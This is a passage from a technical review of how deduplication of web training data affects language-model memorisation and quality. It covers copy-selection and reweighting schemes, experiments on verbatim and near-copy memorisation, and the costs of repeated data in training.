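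### Choosing the survivor

Pipelines differ in which document they keep from each cluster of near-duplicates. Penedo and colleagues kept a random copy when they searched within a single snapshot. When they searched across all snapshots, they kept a copy from the newest one, because they processed the snapshots from newest to oldest. They changed both the scope of the search and the rule for choosing a copy between experiments, so their results don't show how much the choice of copy mattered.

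Choosing a copy at random usually keeps the most common version. If 45 of 50 newspapers cut the last paragraph of an agency story, a randomly chosen copy will lack that paragraph nine times out of ten. Ranking copies by source or quality, as Reflection does, can favour the full version, but the dataset builder then needs a reliable way to score the copies.

The newest copy is more likely to include corrections, and the Olmo 3 team and Okazaki and colleagues both chose it. But keeping the newest copy moves old texts into recent snapshots. If an article from 2014 is still online in 2023, only the 2023 copy is kept. The 2014 snapshot then contains only pages with no later match, so it no longer represents what was on the web that year. This is a problem for anyone who wants to study change over time or train a model on the snapshots in date order.

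### Keeping several copies

A builder can also keep one document from each cluster, record the cluster's size, and later repeat the document a chosen number of times. This allows a thorough search for duplicates without treating a page that had 50 copies the same as a page that had one.

TxT360, a dataset from 2024, used fixed weights based on how many copies a document had: documents with 2 to 5 copies appeared 3 times, those with up to 100 appeared 5 times, those with up to 1,000 appeared 8 times, and those with more than 1,000 appeared 10 times. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) criticise this scheme for giving the most weight to the most repeated documents, which they found to be generally worse. Fixed weights also don't transfer well between languages, since clusters of duplicates tend to be smaller in a small collection.

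FineWeb2 is a multilingual dataset made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its developers deduplicated each language across all the snapshots, applied quality filters, and then repeated some of the remaining documents, a step they call *rehydration*. A document's repetition weight depends on how often the filters rejected documents from duplicate clusters of the same size. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, sizes with a rejection rate above the overall average get 1, and the rest get weights in between.

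With straight-line interpolation, the weight is

*w* = 1 + 9 × (*g* − *f*)/(*g* − *f*ₘᵢₙ),

where *f* is the rejection rate for that cluster size, *g* is the overall rate and *f*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest rate for any size. If the filters reject 60% of all documents, 50% of those with ten copies and 40% of those at the best cluster size, a document with ten copies gets a weight of 5.5.

In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents with no copies and of documents with very many, but rejected those in between less often. Most of the other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern, although the best cluster size varied with the amount of data. This supports the explanation of the original FineWeb result, because it suggests that documents with no copies are worse than average in many languages, not just in an old English snapshot.

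The team trained a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens for each language and stage. The table shows average benchmark scores for six languages, scaled so that random guessing scores 0.

| Language | Before deduplication | After deduplication | After filtering | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
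| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Deduplication alone raised the score by about half a point on average, though scores fell slightly in French and Thai. Filtering added about 2 points and reweighting another 1.4. Changes of a few tenths of a point in one language could be noise, but reweighting added at least a point in all six languages. It didn't help on every task, though. General-knowledge scores fell slightly in Russian and Turkish, for example.

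Training can repeat documents even without reweighting. Judging by its word count, the Thai dataset has only about 47 billion tokens, so a run of 350 billion has to go through it about seven times. Reweighting here changes which documents the model sees most often. The weights come from rejection rates, so the improvement may come more from favouring good documents than from restoring the original number of copies.

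*Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, September 2026) uses a simpler version of this idea on European Portuguese text from 71 collections in Portugal's web archive. The team first removed near-duplicates within each collection, which reduced 731 million documents to 148 million. They then applied a quality classifier and removed near-duplicates across the collections. These last two steps left 24.6 million documents and cut the text from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion.

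Documents from larger clusters get higher weights, but the researchers cap the weight for very large clusters because these usually contain spam or boilerplate. They store the weights alongside the documents, so anyone training a model can choose whether to use them. They did not compare models trained with and without the weights, so the evidence that reweighting helps still comes mainly from FineWeb2.

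Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of how widely people have copied a text. Some of the Portuguese collections cover sites that the archive crawled daily and saved in quarterly batches. A news article that stayed online unchanged could therefore have around 90 copies in one batch even if nobody reprinted it, and its weight would reflect how often the crawler visited.

### The share of a syndicated event

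A small example shows how these choices affect coverage of a news event. Suppose a flood happens in January, and a dataset consists of two snapshots with 1,000 documents each:

- The January snapshot has 60 copies of an agency story about the flood, 40 independent reports, 300 reference pages and 600 other pages.
- The February snapshot has another 20 copies of the agency story, the same 300 reference pages and 680 new pages about other subjects.

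The independent reports and other pages have no copies, and the program finds every match. The table includes TxT360's weights and an invented scheme that sets the weight equal to the cluster size, up to 10.

| Treatment | Copies of agency story | Independent reports | All documents | Flood's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 80 | 40 | 2,000 | 6.0% |
| One copy per snapshot | 2 | 40 | 1,922 | 2.2% |
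| One copy overall | 1 | 40 | 1,621 | 2.5% |
| TxT360 weights | 5 | 40 | 2,225 | 2.0% |
| Cluster size, capped at 10 | 10 | 40 | 1,930 | 2.6% |

All four treatments cut the flood's share by more than half, because most of the coverage was copies. Searching globally leaves the flood with a slightly larger share than searching each snapshot separately, because it also removes the second copy of every reference page. TxT360's weights keep five copies of the agency story but give the flood the smallest share, because they also repeat each of the 300 reference pages three times. Without a cap, weights equal to cluster size would restore the flood's original 6% share.

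The choice of which copy to keep doesn't change the flood's overall share of the data, but it does change its share of each month's snapshot. If the builder keeps the newest copy, the reference pages and the agency story survive only in February. January then has 640 documents, including the 40 independent reports, so the flood makes up 6.3% of that month's data. If the builder keeps a random copy instead, about half of the reference pages stay in January and the flood's share there is about 5%. Keeping the newest copy can therefore raise an old event's share of its snapshot, even after deduplication has removed every reprint.

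## How duplication affects memorisation

A language model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word. The passage could be a private email or a copyrighted article, although reproducing a proverb or a software licence does little harm. A model is far more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data than one that appears once, so developers use deduplication partly to protect privacy.

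### Measures of memorisation

In the most common test for *extractable memorisation*, the tester gives the model the beginning (the *prefix*) of a passage from its training data and compares what the model writes next with the true continuation. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, call a passage "discoverably" memorised if the model completes it exactly. A typical test uses a prefix of 50 tokens and requires the next 50 to match.

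Testers can also have the model generate text without a prompt and search the training data for matches. This measures how much copied text the model produces, but it misses passages that the model would reproduce only after a particular prefix.

The same model can get very different scores on these tests. Suppose it gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.95. With *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, it reproduces the continuation every time. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). Thirty attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 91%. Without the prefix, the model would first have to write the opening by chance, which may be extremely unlikely.

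Greedy decoding can also miss memorised passages. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 at one position and a wrong token 0.5, greedy decoding always fails there, while random sampling picks the correct token almost half the time. Memorisation is also harder to measure in chat models, because their later training makes them less likely to recite text. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that made such models depart from their usual behaviour and produce up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as they did in response to ordinary queries.

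*Membership inference* can detect weaker traces of memorisation. The tester compares the model's loss on passages from its training data with its loss on similar passages that weren't in that data. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC doesn't mean that anyone could extract the passages from the model.

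### Matched models with and without duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) established deduplication as a remedy for memorisation. The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, which they found with a suffix array.

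C4's builders had already removed many duplicates, but MinHash still identified 3% of the documents as near-duplicates, and 7% of the tokens were in repeated passages. One 61-word filler passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

Each model then generated, without a prompt, 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

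| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of between 6 and 14, depending on the method and the length of training.

The researchers also prompted the models with 32-token prefixes and counted a continuation as copied if its edit similarity to the original exceeded 0.8. When the prefix came from a training document with duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 copied the continuation over 40% of the time, compared with under 2% when unprompted.

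The two models trained on deduplicated data copied less, but they continued prefixes from duplicated documents correctly more often than prefixes from unique documents. The researchers suggest that stricter deduplication might be necessary. The gap may also exist because much duplicated web text is formulaic, which makes it easier to continue even when a model has seen only one copy.

Duplicates also distorted measurements of model quality. About 4.6% of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, as did 14.4% of RealNews's. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation examples with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others. In the C4 experiment, the three models had similar perplexities on validation documents without duplicates. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse on documents with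 duplicates because they had seen the same text fewer times in training.

### The effect of the repeat count

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how a model's copying of a training sequence depends on how many times the sequence appears in the training data. They mainly used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained on OpenWebText. Even after near-duplicate removal, that dataset contained millions of 400-character sequences that occurred at least ten times.

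The researchers counted how many times each 100-character sequence appeared in the training data and how often the models generated it. They scaled the results to an amount of generated text equal in size to the training data. At that scale, a model that replayed its training data at random would generate a sequence with ten copies ten times. The real models generated training sequences much less often than that, especially those with few copies. A sequence with ten copies was generated about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

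If the rate followed a power law over this range, doubling the number of copies would multiply it by eight. Kandpal and colleagues didn't explain why the rate rises so steeply, but part of the reason may be that small increases in each token's probability compound over a long passage. For example, raising the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.95 makes a 50-token passage about 15 times as likely.

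Longer training also increased copying. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate at which the model generated copied text, regardless of how many copies of the text the data contained. Deduplication can't prevent this kind of repetition, which depends on how long developers train on the data they keep.

Kandpal and colleagues also retested two of the models from the 2021 experiment. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. The 2021 experiment found a smaller reduction for the same two models, but it measured the share of copied tokens rather than the number of different sequences.

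The researchers then tried to pick out the copied sequences from the rest of the generated text, as someone searching for private data would have to do. For sequences that occurred only once in OpenWebText, the methods did little better than guessing. On the C4 models, the best method scored 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after. Deduplication made copying much rarer, but the remaining copies were about as easy to recognise.

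In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with prefixes instead of letting them generate freely. They found that memorisation increased log-linearly with the number of copies, model size and prefix length. Each tenfold increase in one of these added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages the model completed correctly. The pattern was more complicated across model families.

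This rise looks much slower than the one in the OpenWebText experiment, but the results don't conflict. The prompted test supplies the opening of the passage, and its score cannot exceed 100%. The rate at which a model generates a passage unprompted can keep rising long after the model can reliably complete it from a prompt.

### Texts inserted at controlled rates

Comparing naturally repeated text with unique text can be misleading, since text with many copies is often simpler. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting texts into the training data and choosing at random how often each appeared. The texts included book passages, invented biographies and exam questions. Each occurred between 0 and 256 times, and those with zero copies served as a comparison group.

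The rest of the data came from DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many near-duplicates. To keep the counts accurate, the team deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions.

The table shows how well a membership test based only on the loss separated inserted texts from the comparison group after 500 billion tokens of training. The book passages come from rarely downloaded Project Gutenberg books.

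| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | over 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | over 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no detectable effect on either model. For the book passages, 16 copies had about the same effect on the larger model as 64 copies on the smaller one. A level of duplication that seems safe in a small test model may therefore be too high for a larger one.

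The number of copies at which memorisation becomes detectable also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a significantly lower loss than unseen passages, but the model's ability to reproduce passages word for word became detectable only at 16 copies.

The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. However, the copies were also about five times as far apart during training on the larger set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of spacing. A larger web crawl may also contain more copies of the same text, in which case adding data would dilute it less than in this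 experiment.

In six further runs, the team inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised the texts. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the team spread them over the whole run. Tests during training explain the difference, because they showed that memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose until the last insertion and then declined.

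When a document appears in training can affect whether a model memorises it, even if the number of repeats stays the same. Moving sensitive documents to the beginning would reduce the risk of memorisation, but builders would first have to identify them. Training in date order would put the newest documents at the end, where models memorise most.

### How much near-copies count

These experiments mostly counted exact copies, but web text is often repeated with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether such changes prevent memorisation. They inserted invented 100-token passages into books and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. One copy of a passage gave a membership AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Changing four tokens in each of nine of the ten copies lowered the AUC to 0.87.

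Copyright traps are passages that writers can hide in their work to reveal later whether a model trained on it. Deduplication easily removes traps that are repeated exactly. Four evenly spaced changes to each copy are enough to keep the runs of text shared between copies below 50 tokens, the usual threshold for exact matching.

The final version of this research, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), expresses the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. The researchers first measured how the AUC rises with the number of exact copies. They then trained the model on near-copies, found how many exact copies would give the same AUC, and divided that number by the number of near-copies. A value of 0.65 means that 20 near-copies have about the same effect as 13 exact ones.

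The table gives results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to a 100-token passage | Value of one near-copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
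| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other small models gave similar results for replaced tokens. With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, a near-copy was worth between 0.60 and 0.65 of an exact copy. With 50 replaced, it was still worth between 0.13 and 0.19.

The models responded mainly to shared wording rather than shared meaning. A near-copy with 15 tokens replaced at random was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though such replacements damage a passage's meaning. The paraphrases worth the most also shared the most four-token sequences with the original.

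This may change with scale. Shilov and colleagues continued training small existing models, and note that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* also supports this possibility, but its evidence is about changes to the models' parameters, not whether a model memorises a particular wording.

### Why memorisation survives deduplication

Deduplication usually leaves many near-copies in a dataset. For example, both MinHash and exact matching would usually miss a copy of a 400-word news agency story with every 20th word changed. Only 5% of the words differ, so the copy should still contribute more than half as much to memorisation as an exact one.

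Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a dataset that near-duplicate removal had already cut by about half in bytes. They chose 100 passages that each still appeared word for word about 1,000 times. From a search of 5% of the dataset, they estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits. Even if each near-copy adds only 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, together they add as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the effect of the 1,000 exact copies in the dataset.

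Removing exact matches of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage that differ from it by at most 20 edits, and 6,000 that differ by at most 30. Many near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ in little more than the name and a few details. The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so these numbers don't describe typical text. But SlimPajama contains many such passages, with more than 700,000 sequences that each have at least 1,000 exact copies.

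In the Pile, another large training dataset, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens replaced. Missing these near-copies also distorts research on how repetition affects memorisation. If researchers count ten exact copies of a passage but overlook ten near-copies, they will overestimate how much each exact copy contributes.

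Some dataset builders also reintroduce repetition after removing duplicates. In FineWeb2's reweighting scheme, a document with a weight of 10 appears as often as ten exact copies would. The developers chose the weights without measuring memorisation. Copying rose steeply with repeat count on OpenWebText, so a builder might want to exclude personal or copyrighted text from reweighting.

Even texts without near-duplicates differ in how easily models memorise them. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied this during *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned models on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources, including emails, computer code and FineWeb. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model could complete it from its first 50 tokens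 and the original model could not.

The researchers then built a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using only measurements made before fine-tuning. They measured how well each sequence compressed, how well the model predicted it, and how much one training step on it reduced the loss. For Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.999 across the six sources. Memorised sequences tended to be more compressible and easier for the model to predict, and the model usually learned them faster.

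For these results, the researchers removed near-duplicates from the data used to train and test the classifier, but not from the language model's training data. The experiment shows that the classifier can distinguish sequences by more than their duplicate count, but not how much a model would memorise from a fully deduplicated dataset.

Repeated fragments also remained important for memorisation. The researchers compared memorised sequences with others that were equally easy for the model to learn, and counted how often the eight-token fragments in each sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median count was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. A passage with no near-duplicate may therefore still consist largely of phrases that are repeated elsewhere in the data.

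Distinctive details can also be easy to extract because an unusual name may have only one plausible continuation in the training data, so the name can be enough to prompt the associated text. In the *Hubble* experiments, models could often reproduce an invented person's email address when given only the name. They could complete a random identification number when given the whole preceding biography, but not when given only the name. A test that uses one kind of prompt can therefore miss a detail that another prompt would reveal.

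Larger models memorise more even when the data stay the same. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorisation rate grew as a power of model size, with exponents between 0.39 and 0.83. A model ten times as large would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences. The largest model memorised at least 93% of the sequences that the smallest one did, along with many others.

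Removing the sequences that the classifier rates as riskiest may be a more targeted remedy. When the researchers removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model again, memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on computer code and from 0.039% to zero on FineWeb. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Perplexity on new text from the same sources rose by at most 1.6%, so the model lost little from training on less data. It is not yet known whether this would work for pretraining, where the model has no existing knowledge to use in predicting what it will memorise.

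### Passages and facts

Memorising a passage is different from learning a fact in it. A model might recite a report that a flood closed a bridge in Leeds but fail to answer a direct question about the bridge. It might also answer the question correctly without being able to reproduce any report.

Wei and colleagues tested this difference by replacing the repeated copies of each invented biography with paraphrases, which gave the person's birthplace, university and other details in different words. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases and compared it with the model trained on exact copies.

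When the test gave all but one of a person's details and asked for the missing one from a list, the model trained on exact copies scored 100% and the model trained on paraphrases scored 89%. When the test gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better on biographies repeated many times. Seeing the facts in different wordings apparently made them easier to retrieve outside the original text. However, the result depended on model size and test format. The 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model could not write out the details without a list to choose from.

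Models trained on reworded MMLU exam questions did no better than guessing on the originals. This may reflect the models' limited abilities, because even the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28% on the exam, barely above chance.

If 500 journalists independently report that a flood closed a bridge, near-duplicate removal leaves their reports in place, and the model sees the same fact in 500 wordings. The biographies and the paraphrase results from *The mosaic memory of large language models* suggest that such a topic burst should help the model learn about the closure without making any single report easy to extract, since the reports share even less wording than the paraphrases did.

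If 500 news reports quote the same statement by a mayor, a model is trained on that statement 500 times unless exact matching removes the repeats. Lee et al. (2021) warn that deleting repeated text this way can also remove attributions, and that some tasks depend on memorisation, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

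## How duplication affects model quality

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. The size of this effect depends on the kind of repetition. Developers may train on their whole collection several times, repeating every document equally. If deduplication misses some copies, most documents may occur once while a few occur hundreds of times. A collection may also contain many semantic duplicates, such as translations.

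The measured harm from duplication varies widely. Training for four passes over a whole collection barely reduced model quality in one set of experiments, but in another, repeating 0.1% of the training data about a hundred times wasted a third of the computing power.

### Repeating the whole collection

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on parts of C4 to measure how much repeated tokens help compared with new ones. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes, or *epochs*, over 44 billion tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than when they trained a model of the same size once on 178 billion tokens.

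The researchers fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. For *U* unique tokens and *R* extra passes after the first, it is roughly

*D*′ = *U* × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))).

Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. By this formula, Reflection's average of 1.73 passes is worth 1.71, so the repeated text was almost as useful to the company as new text would have been.

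The formula allows repetition to become useless but not harmful, although the loss rose partway through training in some runs with many passes, such as those with 44. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat repeated tokens as useful data but add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

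where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a constant fitted to the experiments. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, as does halving the amount of unique text. This version predicted the loss better than the earlier formula did, even on Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs.

The two formulas can lead to different decisions. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the best choice according to the 2023 formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes. According to a more detailed version of the new formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.73 compared with 19.34 for the smaller one.

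The effect of repeating data also depends on training settings. *Weight decay* shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update, which helps prevent it from fitting the training data too closely. Raising it to ten times the usual strength reduced *P* by about 70%, so a model could make about three times as many extra passes for the same penalty. But the stronger setting made models worse after a single pass, so it is only worth using when data are scarce. For the main fits, these experiments went up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes.

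### Repeating a small part many times

Copies that survive deduplication are spread much less evenly. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, imitated this by training models on 100 billion tokens each. Usually, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of text repeated to fill that share. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the pool was 0.1% of the data and appeared about 100 times, which raised its loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger pool fewer times, or a smaller pool more often, did less harm.

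The researchers suggest that memorising the pool uses up capacity the model needs for other text. In their rough illustration, the 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 and a model half its size has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

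If memorising repeated text uses up a model's capacity, that would explain why the damage is worst when a medium-sized pool of text is repeated a moderate number of times. A model doesn't have the capacity to memorise a large pool that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny pool takes up little capacity. The worst results came at about the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits this explanation. However, the experiments did not directly measure how much capacity the memorised text used.

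Repeated training data especially harmed the models' ability to copy from earlier in a document. The test for this used the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, pasted 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the most harmful number of repetitions made some models copy as poorly as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to at most a 15% reduction in size. The repetition also weakened *induction heads*, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that whatever followed it then will come next. A model with weak induction heads may struggle, for example, to predict an unusual surname that has already appeared in an article.

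### Repetition in models with matched training budgets

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest models saw far more text per parameter than the largest. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, published in June 2026, describes a similar experiment in which the amount of text increases with model size. The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. They also trained most of the models on amounts ranging from a quarter of that to four times as much.

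The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated set of educational web pages. Repeated text always made up 10% of the training tokens, and only the size of the repeated pool and the number of repeats varied. The largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, including about 690 million tokens of repeated text, which could be 69 million tokens seen ten times, 6.9 million seen 100 times or 690,000 seen 1,000 times. The researchers shuffled the copies among the other documents and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens kept out of training.

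For every model size and training length, loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. At the worst count tested, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The worst count was lower for larger models but changed little with training length.

### How a small rise in loss becomes a large cost

A 3% increase in loss sounds minor, so the researchers converted it into compute, the number of arithmetic operations used for training. Their measure, *compute-equivalent gain*, is the compute that a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute that the run with repetition used. If a run with repeated data has a gain of 0.67, the developers could have reached the same loss without repetition using 67% of the compute. The other 33% is the *compute-equivalent loss*.

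To find these values, the researchers fitted a curve to the six models trained without repetition at the standard budget. For compute *C*, it predicts a held-out loss of

*L* = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^(−0.317).

As compute grows, the loss falls towards the first number but never below it, because no model can predict every word of a text it hasn't seen.

The largest model used about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve predicts a loss of 2.93. With 67% of that compute, the predicted loss is 3.01, an increase of only 2.6%. But the part of the loss above the curve's floor rises from 0.56 to 0.64, or about 14%. This part falls slowly as compute grows, so returning it to 0.56 takes about 1.5 times as much compute.

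The table shows results for the standard budget. The third column gives the value for each size from a trend fitted to the most damaging repeat counts across all runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Most damaging repeat count | Compute lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.7 billion | about 1,360 | 19% |
| 48 million | 1.0 billion | about 980 | 19% |
| 63 million | 1.3 billion | about 750 | 21% |
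| 93 million | 1.9 billion | about 520 | 21% |
| 153 million | 3.1 billion | about 320 | 26% |
| 344 million | 6.9 billion | about 150 | 33% |

For the largest model, the compute loss peaked at about 33% near 100 repeats, while a curve fitted to the same results peaks at about 155 repeats. This difference means little because the peaks are broad and the researchers ran each setting only once.

Processing repeated text took up roughly 10% of the largest model's training compute, but the repetition reduced the model's quality as much as losing about 30% of that compute would have. The repetition must therefore also have interfered with what the model learned from the rest of the text.

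The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers fitted the curve's three constants to only six runs, and a 1% change in the part of the loss above the floor changes the compute estimate by about 3%. The supposedly unrepeated text probably still contained some near-duplicates.

### A simpler model with the same peak

The peak also appears in linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. The regression predicts a number from several measurements but lacks some of the measurements that matter, and the missing ones act like random errors.

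The errors in ten independent examples partly cancel, so the variance of their sum is ten times that of a single error. Ten copies of one example all have the same error, so the variance of the sum is 100 times that of a single error. The regression can easily fit this repeated error as if it were a real pattern, which makes its predictions worse on new examples. With very many copies, the regression already fits the repeated examples almost perfectly, so further copies change little.

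In simulations, the error on new examples was again highest at intermediate repeat counts, and regressions with more measurements did worst with larger repeated pools. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a particular kind of neural network, but the regression is too simple to predict the size of the effect in a language model.

### What about larger models?

The trend in the table follows the formula

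worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^(−0.96),

so a model ten times as large does worst at about one ninth of the repeat count. Extending this far beyond 344 million parameters soon gives strange results. A model with 7 billion parameters would do worst at about 8 repeats, and one with 62 billion would do worst when each document appeared once, which isn't repetition at all. The trend must therefore change at some point, but the experiment can't show where.

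The same problem arises with the size of the most damaging pool, which was about 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 4.5 million for the largest, a 90-fold increase for a model ten times as large. The number of training tokens grew only tenfold, so if both trends continued, the pool would eventually exceed the 10% of training set aside for it. Compute grew about 100-fold between these two models, slightly more than the pool, although the paper describes the pool as growing faster than compute.

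Hernandez and colleagues also predicted from their results that repeating data only twice could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their prediction assumes that the model trains on only 100 billion tokens. They expected less damage in practice because developers train large models for longer.

Duplicate clusters in DCLM-Baseline contain nearly seven documents on average, close to the predicted worst case for a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet a model of that size trained on the dataset performed very well for its time. This is only a rough test of the prediction, because near-duplicates make up far more than 10% of the dataset.

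### Different words, similar training signal

Removing every textual copy would still leave translations and paraphrases. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, from March 2026, tests whether these affect a model in the same way as copies do. The researchers made six altered versions of each of 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup: one with random characters changed, one with about 5% of the words deleted, one with every other character capitalised, and translations into Chinese, French and German.

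For each version, they calculated the *gradient*, a list of numbers giving the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. They compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. As a baseline, they compared pairs of unrelated English documents.

In weaker models, several kinds of altered text were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English document was. These models responded mainly to surface features such as language and capitalisation. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently more similar to the original than unrelated documents were. This gap widened during training, and larger models reached a gap of a given size in fewer steps.

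A capable model therefore learns some of the same things from a document and its translation, but this measurement alone doesn't show that including both is harmful. The translation also gives the model practice in another language, which the developers may want.

### Near neighbours in a large collection

The researchers next looked at how often documents in a large collection have very similar meanings. They converted about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup into embeddings, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each document's nearest neighbour within its sample.

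As a sample grows, each document's nearest neighbour gets closer. Up to about a million documents, the average distance between neighbours shrank at a steady, predictable rate. Beyond about 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a collection of 44 million documents written by language models, this acceleration began at about one tenth of the size.

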